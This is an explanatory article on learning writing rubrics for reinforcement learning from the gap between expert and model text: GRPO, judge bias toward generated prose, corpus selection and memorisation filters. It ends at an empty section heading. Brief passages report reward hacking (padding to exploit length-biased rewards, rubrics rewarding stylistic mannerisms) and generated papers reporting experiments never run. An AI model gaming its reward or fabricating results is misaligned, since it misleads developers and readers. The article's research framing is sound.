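# Learning writing rubrics from the gap between expert and model text

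## What a rubric reward is and why expert text is used to build one

Reinforcement learning trains a language model on its own attempts. The model being trained, here called the writer (the policy in the technical literature), answers a prompt several times, a grader scores the answers, and an algorithm adjusts the writer so that answers like the high-scoring ones become more likely. A rubric reward is a score based on a rubric, which is a short list of weighted criteria in plain language. A second language model, called the judge or in some papers the verifier, marks the text on each criterion, and a formula combines the marks into one number. Researchers have used rubric rewards since 2025 for tasks with no single right answer. A more recent proposal is to learn the rubric by adjusting it until expert human text scores higher than the writer's.

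### Why writing is hard to train

Reinforcement learning has worked best where a program can check the answer, as with maths problems that have known results or code that has tests. Nobody has such a program for the introduction to a scientific paper or the next page of a novel, and *Rubric-Guided Self-Distillation* (2026) says the same of clinical advice and scientific exposition.

Ordinary pretraining does not help much either. The model learns to predict the next word in text of every standard, from forum posts to fine prose. Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) argue in *Aligning Autoresearch* that such a model matches the quality of whatever it is continuing, because nothing in the training objective favours higher quality. The result is usually called AI slop, which means fluent but low-quality generated prose that is, for instance, padded, generic or repetitive. For *Measuring AI "Slop" in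 Text*, Shaib, Chakrabarty and colleagues (2025) asked 19 people from fields such as journalism, linguistics and philosophy to define the term. Irrelevance came up most often (nine answers), followed by factual error and repetition (seven each). However, the copy-editors who later applied the label to whole texts hardly agreed with one another.

The standard remedy is to have people compare pairs of answers. Developers fit a reward model that predicts which answer a rater would choose, then train the writing model on those predictions. The reward model can learn only the distinctions that the raters' choices reflect. If raters cannot tell excellent prose from competent prose, the writing model gets no extra reward for excellent prose. Li and colleagues describe this as the reward model inheriting the annotators' ceiling.

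There is decent evidence that general readers' preferences limit how well a reward model can learn to judge literary prose. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) compared the judgements of 28 readers trained in master of fine arts (MFA) writing programmes with those of 516 college-educated general readers. Each reader saw pairs of excerpts imitating a well-known author, one by an MFA-trained writer and one by a prompted model. The MFA readers strongly preferred the human excerpts for writing quality, with an odds ratio of 0.13 (1 would mean no preference, and lower values favour the human). The general readers leaned toward the model's excerpts, at 1.82. Their agreement with one another was only 0.08 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.41 for the MFA readers. Some of that disagreement reflects differences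 in taste, as the researchers expected. But a reward model fitted to the general readers' choices would learn from labels that are close to random for each pair and favour machine-written text overall.

In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026), expert judges preferred the human excerpt on quality in 82.7% of comparisons, while lay judges preferred it in 44%. *The Reader is the Metric* (2025) tabulates earlier studies and shows a similar split between literary experts and average readers.

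After Chakrabarty and colleagues fine-tuned ChatGPT on a single author's complete works, the MFA readers switched from preferring the human excerpts to mildly preferring the model's on quality (odds ratio 1.87). They had been marking down particular habits, such as clichés, that training on good text removed. The models were GPT-4o and its contemporaries and the excerpts ran to 450 words at most, so the exact preferences may not carry over to current systems or longer work. The difference between the two groups of readers is the more durable finding, and it remained significant after fine-tuning.

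A second weakness of reward models trained on preference data is that they tend to reward surface features such as length and formatting. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives this as a reason to look for alternatives. If a reward model scores longer text higher, a model trained with it can raise its score by padding. This is an example of reward hacking, also called proxy gaming, which means raising the measured reward without improving what the designers wanted it to measure.

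### From criteria to a single number

Rubrics come from education, where examiners use them to make a marking standard explicit. Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, carry the idea over to language models and ask that the criteria be written out in words, organised, separable from one another, and checkable one at a time. Once the judge has marked each criterion, the rubric reward is usually a weighted mean:

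$$R = \frac{\sum_i w_i s_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

Here $s_i$ is the mark on criterion $i$ and $w_i$ is its weight. Dividing by the total weight keeps rewards comparable between rubrics with different numbers of criteria. Gunjal and colleagues used yes-or-no marks in this formula, and Li and colleagues used whole numbers from 0 to 10.

Suppose the writer has drafted the introduction to a scientific paper. The four criteria below come from a rubric that Li and colleagues learned for this task, and the weights come from ranges in that rubric. The marks are invented.

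| Criterion | Weight | Mark | Weight × mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope discipline: contains only what belongs in an introduction | 0.40 | 5 | 2.0 |
| Selective synthesis: picks out the points this section needs | 0.30 | 8 | 2.4 |
| Conciseness: every sentence does some work | 0.20 | 7 | 1.4 |
| Precision: the details it does include are exact and relevant | 0.10 | 9 | 0.9 |
| Rubric reward | 1.00 | | 6.7 |

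The draft lost the most on scope because it included a sentence about the model's architecture that belonged in the methods section. Under this rubric, one such sentence caps the scope mark at 5. If the writer had left it out and earned a 9, the reward would have risen to 8.3. A perfect mark for precision would have added only 0.1. The weights therefore determine which improvements raise the reward most, and a badly chosen weight will push the writer toward prose nobody wanted.

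Li and colleagues then multiply the result by a length penalty, which a program computes from the word count. A draft between 88% and 115% of the target length keeps its full score. Outside that range, the score falls to zero over a further 20% of the target length, so a draft for a 300-word task scores zero above about 405 words.

A judge can also combine the criteria itself. In what Gunjal and colleagues call implicit aggregation, the judge reads the whole rubric and returns one overall score from 1 to 10. This method gave their best results, and developers don't have to tune weights. But unlike with a weighted mean, nobody can see afterwards which criterion moved the score.

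### How GRPO uses the reward

A reward of 6.7 means little by itself. The training algorithm has to know whether 6.7 is good for this prompt, and the algorithm in most of this work, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), finds out by comparison. The Chinese company DeepSeek introduced it in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). Its predecessor, PPO, trained a second network, typically about as large as the writer, to estimate how much reward to expect. GRPO drops that network. The writer produces a group of answers to the same prompt, and the group's average reward serves as the expectation. Each answer then receives an advantage:

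$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

where $r_i$ is the reward of answer $i$, and the mean and standard deviation run over the group. Take four drafts of the same introduction. Draft A is the one from the table above, and draft B is the version without the stray sentence. The group mean is 6.5 and the standard deviation 1.17.

| Draft | Reward | Distance from mean | Advantage | Effect of the update |
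|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6.7 | +0.2 | +0.17 | slightly more likely |
| B | 8.3 | +1.8 | +1.54 | much more likely |
| C | 5.2 | −1.3 | −1.11 | less likely |
| D | 5.8 | −0.7 | −0.60 | less likely |

The update reinforces A and B and discourages C and D. *OR Else* (2026) notes that the advantages vary slightly with the convention for computing the standard deviation, but their signs stay the same. The full algorithm also limits the size of each step and penalises the writer for drifting far from its reference copy. Groups are larger in practice. DeepSeek sampled 64 answers per question, while Gunjal et al. and Li et al. both used 16.

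Every word in a draft receives the same advantage, so the stray sentence in draft A gets the same small boost as the good sentences around it. The writer learns to leave such sentences out only over many comparisons, as drafts without them keep scoring higher. GRPO also compares the drafts only with each other, so if all four are slop, it still reinforces the least bad one. If all four earn the same reward, the writer learns nothing from the prompt.

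The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that dividing by the standard deviation inflates advantages where rewards barely vary. If four drafts had rewards of 6.6, 6.5, 6.5 and 6.4, the first would get an advantage of 1.41, almost what draft B got for scoring 1.8 points above average. A tenth of a point may be just noise in the judge's marking, but GRPO still trains the model on it, which is one reason the quality of the judge matters so much.

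### Where rubric rewards came from

Researchers mainly used rubrics to evaluate language models before using them for training. In 2025, Gunjal and colleagues at Scale AI used rubrics as a reward for reinforcement learning. A language model with access to reference answers wrote a rubric of 7 to 20 items for each of roughly 40,000 medical and scientific questions. The team then trained a small model on the resulting rewards with GRPO. On HealthBench, a set of clinical conversations with grading criteria written by physicians, the best version scored up to 31% higher in relative terms than a model trained with a judge that gave scores out of ten without a rubric. Some of that gain may come from fitting the judge, because GPT-4o-mini did the grading in both training and evaluation. A 7% gain on a multiple-choice science test is harder to explain this way.

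A follow-up comparison in the same paper suggests why expert text is useful for building rubrics. Models trained on rubrics that a language model wrote without seeing a reference answer scored 32.0% on HealthBench, while those trained on rubrics written with the reference answer scored 35.9%. Human-written rubrics gave about the same result as the latter (34.8%). Rubrics written without the reference barely beat the simpler method of asking a judge to compare each answer with the reference directly (31.7%), so much of the value seems to have come from the reference answer used to write the rubric. Models trained only to imitate expert answers, without reinforcement learning, scored just 20.4%.

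By 2026, rubric-based reinforcement learning had spread widely. *Rubric-Guided Self-Distillation*, which proposes an alternative, calls it "increasingly" the "default recipe" for open-ended tasks. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) applies the same weighted mean to long research reports, and *Writer-R1* (2026) brings rubrics to open-ended writing. *EvoRS* (2026) traces how rubrics moved from broad principles to criteria for each task, and then to criteria that developers regenerate during training. But someone or something still has to supply the standard. In *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (2026), human experts write the criteria, which is a sound but laborious method.

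### Expert text as the standard

The method used to build rubrics for medical answers works less well for prose. Any correct answer about a drug dose must share certain facts with the reference answer, so a checklist of those facts is a fair test. But a good next page of a novel need not include the same events as the original page, so a checklist of those events would reward the writer for guessing the plot.

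Li and colleagues at Meta's research laboratory FAIR use expert text to build the rubric. Plenty of good writing has already been published, and each piece can serve as a standard without new annotation. The researchers hide a passage from a well-written paper or novel and ask a model to write the missing part. This gives them two texts for the same task, of which the human one is presumed to be better. They then look for a set of criteria that scores the human passage higher than the model's. Their aim is to increase the expert-model gap, which is the expert text's score minus the model text's score for the same task, averaged over examples. Once the gap is positive, they train the writing model with the rubric as its reward. They call the method Reinforcement Learning from eXpert-Aligned Rubrics, or RL-XAR.

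The method rests on the claim that standard reinforcement learning is already enough to produce very good writing, and that models write slop because their rewards favor it. A rubric built from expert text can fix this only if the human passage is better in most pairs and the rubric identifies why. The second condition is harder to meet, because expert and generated text also differ in many ways unrelated to quality, such as how often they use semicolons. A rubric based on those differences would still score expert text higher, but it would reward a model for copying the mannerisms of good prose.

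Developers therefore begin by testing the grader. If it already ranks expert text above the model's, it needs no repair, but if it ranks the model's text higher, it will train the model toward slop. They then choose the expert texts, which limit how high the standard can be. Next, they learn the rubric from the gap between expert and model text and train the model against it, repeating this if necessary because a better model shows different weaknesses. Finally, they check the trained model with readers and measures that played no part in its reward.

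## Testing whether a grader recognises expert writing

If a grader scores a model's prose above an expert's, training on those scores will reinforce the model's prose while the reward keeps rising. The first step is therefore to find out which text the grader scores higher. This takes only some expert passages, a model's attempts at the same passages, and a few hundred calls to the grader.

### The test on scientific papers

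Li and colleagues ran the test on computer science papers. They removed one section from a paper (the abstract, introduction, related work or conclusion) and had a model write the missing section from the rest, at about the original length. A judge then saw the paper with both versions and had to name the better one. They prompted the judge to act as an expert reviewer for a leading machine-learning venue, to weigh clarity, precision, fit and substance, and not to assume that either version was the original. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol served as both writers and judges.

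A language model's verdict can depend on the order of the texts, so the judge compared each pair twice, once in each order. A version won only if the judge chose it both times. If the verdict changed, the pair counted as a tie.

The judges preferred the model's section in 63.5% to 84.6% of cases, depending on which model wrote and which one judged. Since the model had to match the original length, a preference for longer text can't explain much of this result.

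The top of that range is much stronger evidence than the bottom. The test probably used 52 sections, the number in the paper's small set of high-quality examples, because the two ends of the range correspond to 33 and 44 wins out of 52. A judge that tossed a coin for each section would almost never reach 44 wins, but it would produce a split at least as lopsided as 33 to 19, in either direction, about 7% of the time. The 52 sections are also less varied than sections from 52 separate papers would be, since they come from only 13 papers, four from each. No judge favoured the human authors, but the mildest result might reflect indifference rather than a real preference for the model.

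Adding a rubric made things worse. The researchers had GPT-5.6 write a meta-prompt, which is an instruction that tells a language model how to write a rubric for a given task. Under the rubrics that came out of it, the model's section scored higher than the human one every time. The basic meta-prompt in the paper suggests why. It asks for criteria that name the concrete claims, methods and results a strong section must convey. A model with the whole paper in front of it can fit in a good many of them, whereas a human author leaves most of them for other sections. The rubric then marks the author down for each omission. (A rubric learned from expert text later reversed the result.)

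One could object that the judges were right because the models wrote better sections. Li and colleagues didn't have human readers compare the two versions. To choose the papers, they had Muse Spark 1.1, a Meta model, score 400 for writing quality and kept the top 13. No person vouched for the prose, but these were the human papers a language model had rated highest, and the judges still preferred the generated versions.

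### Comparing judges with human readers

Settling the objection requires qualified people to judge the same kind of pair. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) did this for literature reviews in *LitReview Arena*. They recruited 105 people with experience writing AI research papers and gave them topics from their own areas. Each expert compared two drafts without knowing whether a person or an AI system had written them. In the 904 comparisons between a human draft and a machine draft where the expert picked a winner for overall usefulness, the machine draft won 208 (23%).

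The researchers then gave 500 of the comparisons to a language-model judge, Qwen3-235B, and converted both sets of verdicts into Elo ratings, which are used in chess. Under the usual formula, a player rated 400 points above an opponent should win about ten games out of eleven.

| Author of the draft | Experts' rating | Judge's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 1669 | 310 |
| GPT-5.2 | 1449 | 2490 |
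| Sonar Deep Research | 1286 | 2096 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1136 | 1068 |
| Qwen Deep Research | 1117 | 1370 |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 874 | 761 |
| Qwen3 235B | 836 | 923 |
| Grok 4 | 799 | 521 |
| GLM 4.6 | 434 | 251 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 400 | 165 |

The experts ranked the human drafts first, 220 points ahead of GPT-5.2, while the judge ranked them eighth out of ten, more than 2,000 points behind GPT-5.2. Yet the judge ranked the nine AI systems almost exactly as the experts did, with only two pairs of adjacent systems swapped. A developer who had tested the judge only on AI systems would have thought it excellent. Its fault appears only when it compares human text with AI text, and the expert-model gap consists entirely of such comparisons.

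Adding a second model as a judge would not have exposed the problem either. DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen agreed with each other on overall usefulness about 75% of the time, while Qwen agreed with the experts only 61% of the time. The experts agreed with one another 86% of the time, so Qwen's low agreement with them isn't due to the question being unanswerable. Zhao and colleagues interpret the agreement between the two models as a sign of shared preferences, such as for fluency and tidy formatting.

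The extreme ratings in the table come from one judge, and stronger models may do better. With the same plain instructions, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced rankings that correlated with the experts' at 0.77 and 0.81, where 1 means an identical order. Qwen's correlated at 0.47. However, a high correlation over ten competitors doesn't rule out the error that matters here. A judge that ordered the nine AI systems perfectly but dropped the humans from first place to sixth would still score 0.82.

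Peer review shows a similar pattern. *LLM-REVal* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2025) used a system built on DeepSeek models to generate papers on the same keywords as 100 human submissions to ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. A simulated review panel running on DeepSeek-R1 then scored all the papers. Within matched pairs, the machine paper scored higher 66% of the time and the human paper 26%. To save time, the system predicted its results, so the generated papers reported experiments that nobody had run.

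In a small sample of 15 of the pairs, human annotators chose the human paper in 56.7% of cases and the machine paper in 33.3%. The researchers picked the pairs where the panel's scores had differed most, so the disagreement may be larger than it would be across all the papers. The preference for machine papers also appeared when GPT-4o, Qwen3 and Gemini 2.5 did the reviewing instead of DeepSeek.

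As with the literature reviews, the reviewer had seemed reliable in an ordinary check. On 100 human papers, half of which the conference had accepted, it predicted the decision correctly 73.7% of the time, and its scores had a correlation of 0.50 with those of human reviewers. It could tell better human papers from worse ones reasonably well and still misjudge human papers relative to generated ones.

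The same researchers tested the cause more directly by having a language model reword human papers paragraph by paragraph while keeping the content. After it had reworded 40% of the text, the average review score rose from 5.69 to 5.94, just below the acceptance threshold of 6. Some of that increase could reflect real improvement, because clearer phrasing deserves a higher score. But the research was unchanged, and the wording had become statistically more like generated text.

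The evidence is weaker for fiction. In *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models*, Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026) collected 100 short stories by users of a Reddit writing forum and 100 by five recent models, and asked 115 people to rate them blind, from 1 to 5, on eleven qualities. The readers saw little difference, with average ratings for overall creativity of 3.16 for the human stories and 3.27 for the models'. Only authenticity and elaboration differed significantly, both in the models' favour. The judge, Llama 3.3 70B, rated the models' stories significantly higher on all eleven qualities and gave every one of them full marks for creativity, originality, fluency and three other qualities.

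The Reddit authors were not selected for expertise, so this study can't show that a judge fails to recognise expert work. The human ratings are flawed too, because 105 of the 115 raters were native Italian speakers who could read the stories in Italian, and the Italian versions of the human stories were machine translations. Still, the judge's scores showed a large and consistent difference where readers saw almost none. The full marks are also a problem for training, because GRPO has no signal to train on when a judge gives every draft a 5.

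### Which readers should set the standard

Human readers are the authority in these comparisons, but they disagree, as the MFA-trained and general readers did over literary excerpts. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* helps explain the split, because its judges had to write a few sentences defending each choice. The lay judges mostly wrote about flow, organisation and clarity, and often praised a text for being easier to follow. The experts wrote about narrative voice, characters' inner lives, imagery and syntax, and whether these served the piece's meaning.

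*The Reader is the Metric* reaches much the same explanation with a different method. It modelled individual readers' preferences from measurable features of stories and found two broad profiles. One group, mostly non-experts, gave most weight to readability and surface richness, while the other, mostly experts, cared more about how themes develop and how the emotional tone shifts. So the groups disagree partly because they want different things from a text, and averaging their votes would produce a standard that neither group holds.

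Which group should decide depends on what the writing is for. A company that wants product descriptions its customers enjoy has good reason to ask its customers. Li and colleagues at Meta want expert-level prose, so the relevant readers are people who write or edit the genre. A college education is not enough, as the study by Chakrabarty and colleagues showed.

Expert readers don't always prefer the human text, though. The MFA-trained judges chose it in 82.7% of comparisons with prompted models, but once the researchers had fine-tuned ChatGPT on an author's complete works, the judges chose the model's excerpt in 62%. Their agreement with one another on quality also rose from 0.41 to 0.67, where 1 is perfect, which makes it hard to dismiss the reversal as confusion.

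The two papers that report this result probably describe one experiment, so they shouldn't count as independent confirmation. Both have 28 expert writers who also acted as judges, 50 famous authors to imitate, three language models and excerpts of up to 450 words. The lay groups differ in size, at 131 and 516. The results go in the same direction, but the percentages don't quite match, perhaps because the judgements were selected or combined differently. Chakrabarty and colleagues give the fine-tuned model a 58% chance of winning on quality with expert readers, compared with 62% in the other paper. For prompted models, their odds ratio converts to roughly 73% in favour of the human excerpt, compared with 82.7% in the other paper.

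The reversal matters for testing a grader because the test treats the human passage as the right answer. That assumption would usually have held with a prompted model from that experiment, but with the fine-tuned one, a grader that always chose the human text would have disagreed with the experts more often than not. A developer therefore has to check that qualified readers prefer the human passages to the output of the particular model used in the test.

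The experiment also gives some idea of what the experts disliked. Pangram, a program that detects AI text, flagged 97% of the prompted excerpts and only 3% of the fine-tuned ones. MFA-trained readers were less likely to choose a prompted excerpt the more detectable it was, and fine-tuning greatly weakened that link. General readers did not show this aversion. The stylistic features that the researchers measured, of which cliché density mattered most, accounted for only about 16% of the link between detectability and the experts' dislike. A rubric that only penalised clichés would therefore miss most of what put these readers off, which is still unidentified.

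### Hiding the source

People judge a text differently when they think they know who wrote it. This attribution bias can distort the test in either direction. If readers see the label "AI", their marks will partly reflect what they think of AI.

The interviews that followed the fiction experiment show how learning the source of a text can change a reader's standards. Of the 28 writers, 21 returned to discuss their choices and learned that excerpts they had preferred came from a model. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* reports that some began to question their criteria for good writing, while others shifted their attention from the text to the differences between how humans and machines write. If the researchers had revealed the sources before collecting the votes, they could not have separated the readers' view of the prose from their view of its author.

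The source of each text should also be hidden from language-model judges, since the instructions or the layout can reveal it. The two texts should have the same formatting, with no headings such as "original" or "generated" and no leftover remarks from the generating model about its task. The judge may also recognise published passages from its training data.

Hiding the source of a text ensures that any preference the judge still shows comes from the writing, but the judge can still be unfair. Tutone and colleagues gave their judge only the text of each story, and it still favoured the models' stories on every quality.

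### Running the test and deciding when to stop

With more pairs, the test can detect a smaller preference. The table gives the number of expert wins needed to reject random choice at the usual 5% level, excluding pairs where the judge's verdict changed when the two texts were shown in the opposite order.

| Pairs with a clear winner | Expert wins needed | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 33 | 66% |
| 100 | 61 | 61% |
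| 200 | 115 | 57.5% |

The test should use at least a hundred pairs of expert and model passages, with each expert passage taken from a different work. Passages from the same work share an author, a subject and an editor, so an extra one adds less information than a passage from a new work. The model's passage should be as long as the original, and the model should be the one the developer plans to train, perhaps with one or two others for comparison.

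Before the grader is run, two or three people who know the genre should compare the pairs blind. The main test then uses the pairs where they agree that the human text is better. If they often prefer the model's text, either the expert passages aren't good enough for this purpose or the model already writes too well to learn much from them.

Any pairs where the readers preferred the model's version are worth keeping as a control. A grader that has only learned to spot human authorship will still choose the human text in these pairs, whereas one that recognises quality should agree with the readers. As a second control, the developer has a model rephrase some expert passages without changing their content and asks the readers whether the new versions are better. If the grader prefers the new versions and the readers don't, the grader is rewarding the sound of generated prose.

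Next, a pairwise judge compares every pair in both orders. If its verdict flips on a large share of the pairs, it also fails, even if the remaining verdicts look good. A rubric-based grader that scores each text separately should instead score each text several times, because a gap smaller than its variation between runs could be noise.

The test applies to a judge and a rubric together, so changing either one requires a new test. Li and colleagues at Meta found that rubrics which led stronger judges to favour human-written stories and Wikipedia articles failed with the smaller Qwen3.5-27B, which scored the model's text higher on average. A developer who tests with a stronger judge and then trains with a weaker one has not tested the grader that sets the reward.

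The project should stop if the grader usually picks the model's text or if its choices look random. In the second case, the reward would consist of noise and the grader's bias towards certain surface habits. Every pairwise set-up in the test on scientific papers failed by this standard, including the mildest. If that test did have 52 pairs, the human sections needed 34 wins to pass, but they got at most 19, and none with the generated rubric. A developer with results like these has to repair the rubric or replace the grader before training starts.

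## Choosing the expert texts and building the comparison pairs

Repairing a rubric requires pairs of texts where the developer already knows which one is better. RL-XAR makes each pair by hiding one passage of a published work, which is the expert continuation, and having a model write its own version from the remaining context. Since both versions fill the same gap in the same work, neither can score higher merely for having a better subject.

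Li and colleagues presume that the human passage in each pair is better because of its source, and they don't check individual pairs. Their choice of works therefore matters a great deal.

### The three collections

For a scientific paper, the context is everything before and after the missing section, and the model may not invent numbers or citations. For a novel, the model is given about 2,500 words and writes the next 300 or so. The researchers cut the text at the end of a sentence, within the middle 60% of the book and never across a chapter heading, so the model always continues a story that is well under way.

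The third task is to write a section of a Wikipedia article. Li and colleagues say in their main text that the model gets only the article's title and the section heading, but in their appendix they say it gets the title and the preceding text. Either way, the model has to supply most of the facts from memory, whereas for a paper it can find them in the context. A human section could therefore score higher because its author looked up facts, which has little to do with prose.

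The table uses the main text's figures where the two accounts differ.

| | Papers | Novels | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | S2ORC, a corpus of academic papers | Project Gutenberg | English Wikipedia |
| Evidence of quality | Ratings by Muse Spark 1.1 | Nobel and Pulitzer prizes | Featured or Good Article status |
| Examples for learning the rubric | 52 | 52 | 42 |
| Of these, kept aside for validation | 20 | 20 | 12 |
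| Examples for training the writer | 2,244 | 2,290 | 1,187 |
| Validation examples for the writer | 360 | 310 | 162 |

The 2,244 paper examples are four sections from each of 561 papers. The appendix gives 2,243, but the difference is harmless. In the main text, the 42 Wikipedia examples include the 12 validation examples, but the appendix describes those as "a further 12", which would bring the total to 54.

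The sets used to learn rubrics are tiny compared with those used to train the writer. For papers, eight works provide the 32 sections used to learn the rubric, and another five provide the 20 sections used to validate it. A set this small can be enough to learn a page or two of instructions, as opposed to the weights of a network. But sections of one paper resemble each other, so the 20 validation sections are closer to five independent observations. All 13 papers also came through the same selection, so if it favoured some quirk of style, the quirk would appear in both sets and the validation score would not reveal it. According to the appendix, the same 13 papers are also the source of the test examples, whereas novels and Wikipedia each have 60 separate ones.

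### Who vouches for the quality

The expert papers were selected using ratings from a language model, Muse Spark 1.1. It rated each paper on eight qualities, including clarity, motivation and conciseness, and gave an overall mark from 1 to 10 that didn't have to be their average. In the first experiment on learning a rubric, the same model also wrote the rubrics, produced the competing sections and judged both versions.

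The rubric-learning and test sets contain novels by winners of the Nobel Prize in Literature and early winners of the Pulitzer Prize for the Novel. People award these prizes, which makes them a much more independent sign of quality, but they are only loosely tied to the passages used. A Nobel honours an author's work as a whole, and the researchers preferred each author's less-read books over the ones that made the author famous, to reduce the chance that a model had memorised the text. This probably lowers the quality only slightly, since a laureate's minor novel is still likely to be much better than the average book.

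It is unclear whether the prize rule applies to the 229 books used to train the writer, which the appendix describes only as public-domain books from Project Gutenberg. During training, the rubric comes from the context alone and the judge scores only the writer's text, so the author's continuation does little more than set the target length. The books still affect the result because the writer has to match the voice of the story so far, and a dull book gives it a dull voice to match.

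Wikipedia articles earn Featured or Good status through review by other editors. Reviewers look at accuracy, sourcing and coverage as well as prose, so a Featured article can be thorough but rather flat to read. Li and colleagues took articles with at least three substantial sections and favoured those with few recent page views.

### Keeping memorised passages out

Most of these texts have been public for years, and many are probably in the models' training data. If a model reproduces the missing passage from memory, both texts in the pair are the author's, and there is no difference to learn from.

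The researchers therefore test the model at temperature 0, where it always picks the most probable next token. They drop an example if the output reproduces more than 5% of the original's 13-grams (sequences of 13 consecutive words) or contains 20 or more consecutive words from the original.

The two rules catch different kinds of copying. A 300-word passage contains 288 overlapping 13-grams, so an output breaks the 5% limit once it reproduces 15 of them. One copied run of 20 words contains only eight, so it stays under that limit but breaks the second rule. Three separate copied runs of 19 words don't break the second rule, but they contain 21 of the 13-grams in total, which is over the 5% limit.

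Choosing little-read works also helps. In *Memorization*, Ma, Domingo and colleagues (2025) got Llama 3 70B to reconstruct *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland* very closely from its first 500 tokens. They had less success with other books, and the share they could extract rose with a book's popularity.

A passage that passes the filter may still be familiar to the model, because at temperature 0 the test checks only one of the continuations the model could produce. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) argues that measuring the probability that the model produces the passage should miss fewer memorised texts. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) adds that failure to extract a text is not evidence that it was absent from the training data.

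The effect of any leftover memory depends on which model has it. If the writer has partly memorised the passage, its output will be closer to the original, which shrinks the expert-model gap and makes the comparison stricter. If the judge recognises a classic, it may score it generously, which widens the gap for a reason unrelated to the writing. The second error is worse because the wider gap looks like success. Li and colleagues refer only to "a model" when describing the filter, so they may never have tested the judge. It is also unclear whether they applied the filter to the scientific papers.

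### Matching the length

When the researchers gave no target length, models tended to write paper sections that were too long, sometimes two or three times as long as the originals, and the extra length tended to raise their rubric scores. The researchers therefore state the length of the human passage in every task and ask the model to stay within about 15% of it. The reward also includes a length penalty to reinforce this instruction.

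Pairs of unequal length would cause two problems. At first, the model's longer text would win because it covers more. Then, when an optimiser searched for criteria that favour the human text, brevity would be the quickest to find, and a writer trained on that rubric would learn to write short texts.

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) links errors of this kind in preference models to their training data. In that data, certain surface features were unevenly distributed between the answers people chose and those they rejected. On pairs built to isolate such features, model preferences conflicted with the majority human preference in 39.4% of evaluations.

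Length control has drawbacks too. Strong models can hit the target, but Li and colleagues noticed that they spend much of their reasoning on counting words. The target also tells the model how much the author decided the passage needed to cover, so these pairs can't show whether the model would have stopped at the right point without it.

### The gap may reflect the source

Length is the easiest difference between expert and model text to control. The many other differences are the main threat to the method, because a rubric can widen the score gap by rewarding any of them.

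The novels show how this could happen. They are out of copyright, so most are about a century old or older, and their style belongs to that period. The human passages have 0.91 semicolons per 100 words, compared with 0.15 for the untrained Qwen3.5-27B, and their sentences average 17 words, compared with 13. A criterion that favoured long sentences full of semicolons would score the laureates' passages higher without measuring anything that makes them good.

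Some of this is legitimate, because the task is to match the author's voice, and the voice of a novel from 1920 includes its punctuation. But after training on the rubric reward, the writer's sentences averaged 27 words, while the authors' sentences averaged 17, so matching the voice doesn't fully explain their length.

The other collections also have features that show where the text came from. Wikipedia's editors enforce a house style. Academic papers follow the conventions of their field, and text extracted from PDFs can contain stray citation marks that no model would produce.

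A grader that relies on a text's source can look excellent in tests. Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2025), in *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?*, assembled 4,729 judgements of writing quality from five datasets and tried the AI detector Pangram on them. Choosing the text that Pangram rated less machine-made was right every time in the dataset that paired human text with generated text. It was right only 47.3% of the time, close to chance, in the dataset that paired excerpts by award-winning authors with imitations by MFA students.

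The same problem can affect models trained specifically to judge writing. Two of the reward models that Chakrabarty and colleagues built scored 99.8% and 100% on the human–AI pairs, so they appeared equally good. On the pairs of human texts, the first scored 67.3% and the second 43.0%.

In *Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?* (2025), 19 annotators correctly distinguished human text from machine text 87.6% of the time across 16 datasets. But they did not always prefer the human text, particularly when they couldn't clearly tell which text was human.

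In early experiments for *StoryAlign*, Xia, Peng and colleagues (2026) trained a reward model for fiction on human stories paired directly with generated ones. The model converged quickly but performed poorly, which they attributed mainly to the large difference in quality and to surface differences between the two sources. The task was too easy, so the model learned little that helped it with closer comparisons.

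A rubric is somewhat safer than a trained network here because the difference must be written as four to six plain-language criteria. Anyone who reads "uses more semicolons" will see that something is wrong. But a respectable-sounding criterion such as "syntactic richness" could reward the same habit unnoticed.

### What happens with worse human writing

One way to separate the effect of source from that of quality is to compare human papers that differ in quality. Li and colleagues grouped human papers by high, medium and low writing quality and used the learned rubrics to score them against GPT-5.6's writing. If the rubrics only detected human authorship, the gap between the human and GPT-5.6 scores should be about the same in every group.

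| Quality of the human papers | Expert-model gap against GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|
| High | +1.39 |
| Medium | +0.95 |
| Low | +0.37 |

The gap shrinks steadily as the human writing gets worse, so the rubrics must measure something besides human authorship. The result also supports selecting good papers, since weak ones would leave the optimiser with very little gap.

The low bin is harder to interpret because the human papers beat GPT-5.6 even there. Mediocre researchers may still write better sections than GPT-5.6. But if their sections are no better than the model's, the remaining gap of 0.37 is a bonus for being written by humans, and it would account for about a quarter of the gap in the high bin. If their sections are worse, the bonus is larger.

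The check is also partly circular, because the quality ratings came from Muse Spark 1.1. The researchers learned the rubric on the papers that Muse Spark had rated highest, with Muse Spark as the judge, so the result was likely to favour papers that Muse Spark rates highly. The rating scale and the rubric also overlap, since both reward conciseness. Using GPT-5.6 as the competing writer doesn't remove this problem, because the order of the bins still depends on Muse Spark's ratings. The result is good evidence that the rubrics measure more than human authorship, but much weaker evidence that they measure what an expert reader would call quality.

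Prizes and editorial review avoid the circularity because people made those judgments without using any of these models. However, the researchers report the comparison by quality only for papers, where the human evidence is weakest. Wikipedia would suit it better. Its editors grade articles on a scale from stubs to Featured Articles, so a developer could compare sections from high- and low-graded articles on similar subjects. People would have written all the texts, in the same house style. For fiction, a developer could compare the laureates with forgotten novelists of the same decade to control for period style.

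### Building pairs that hide the source

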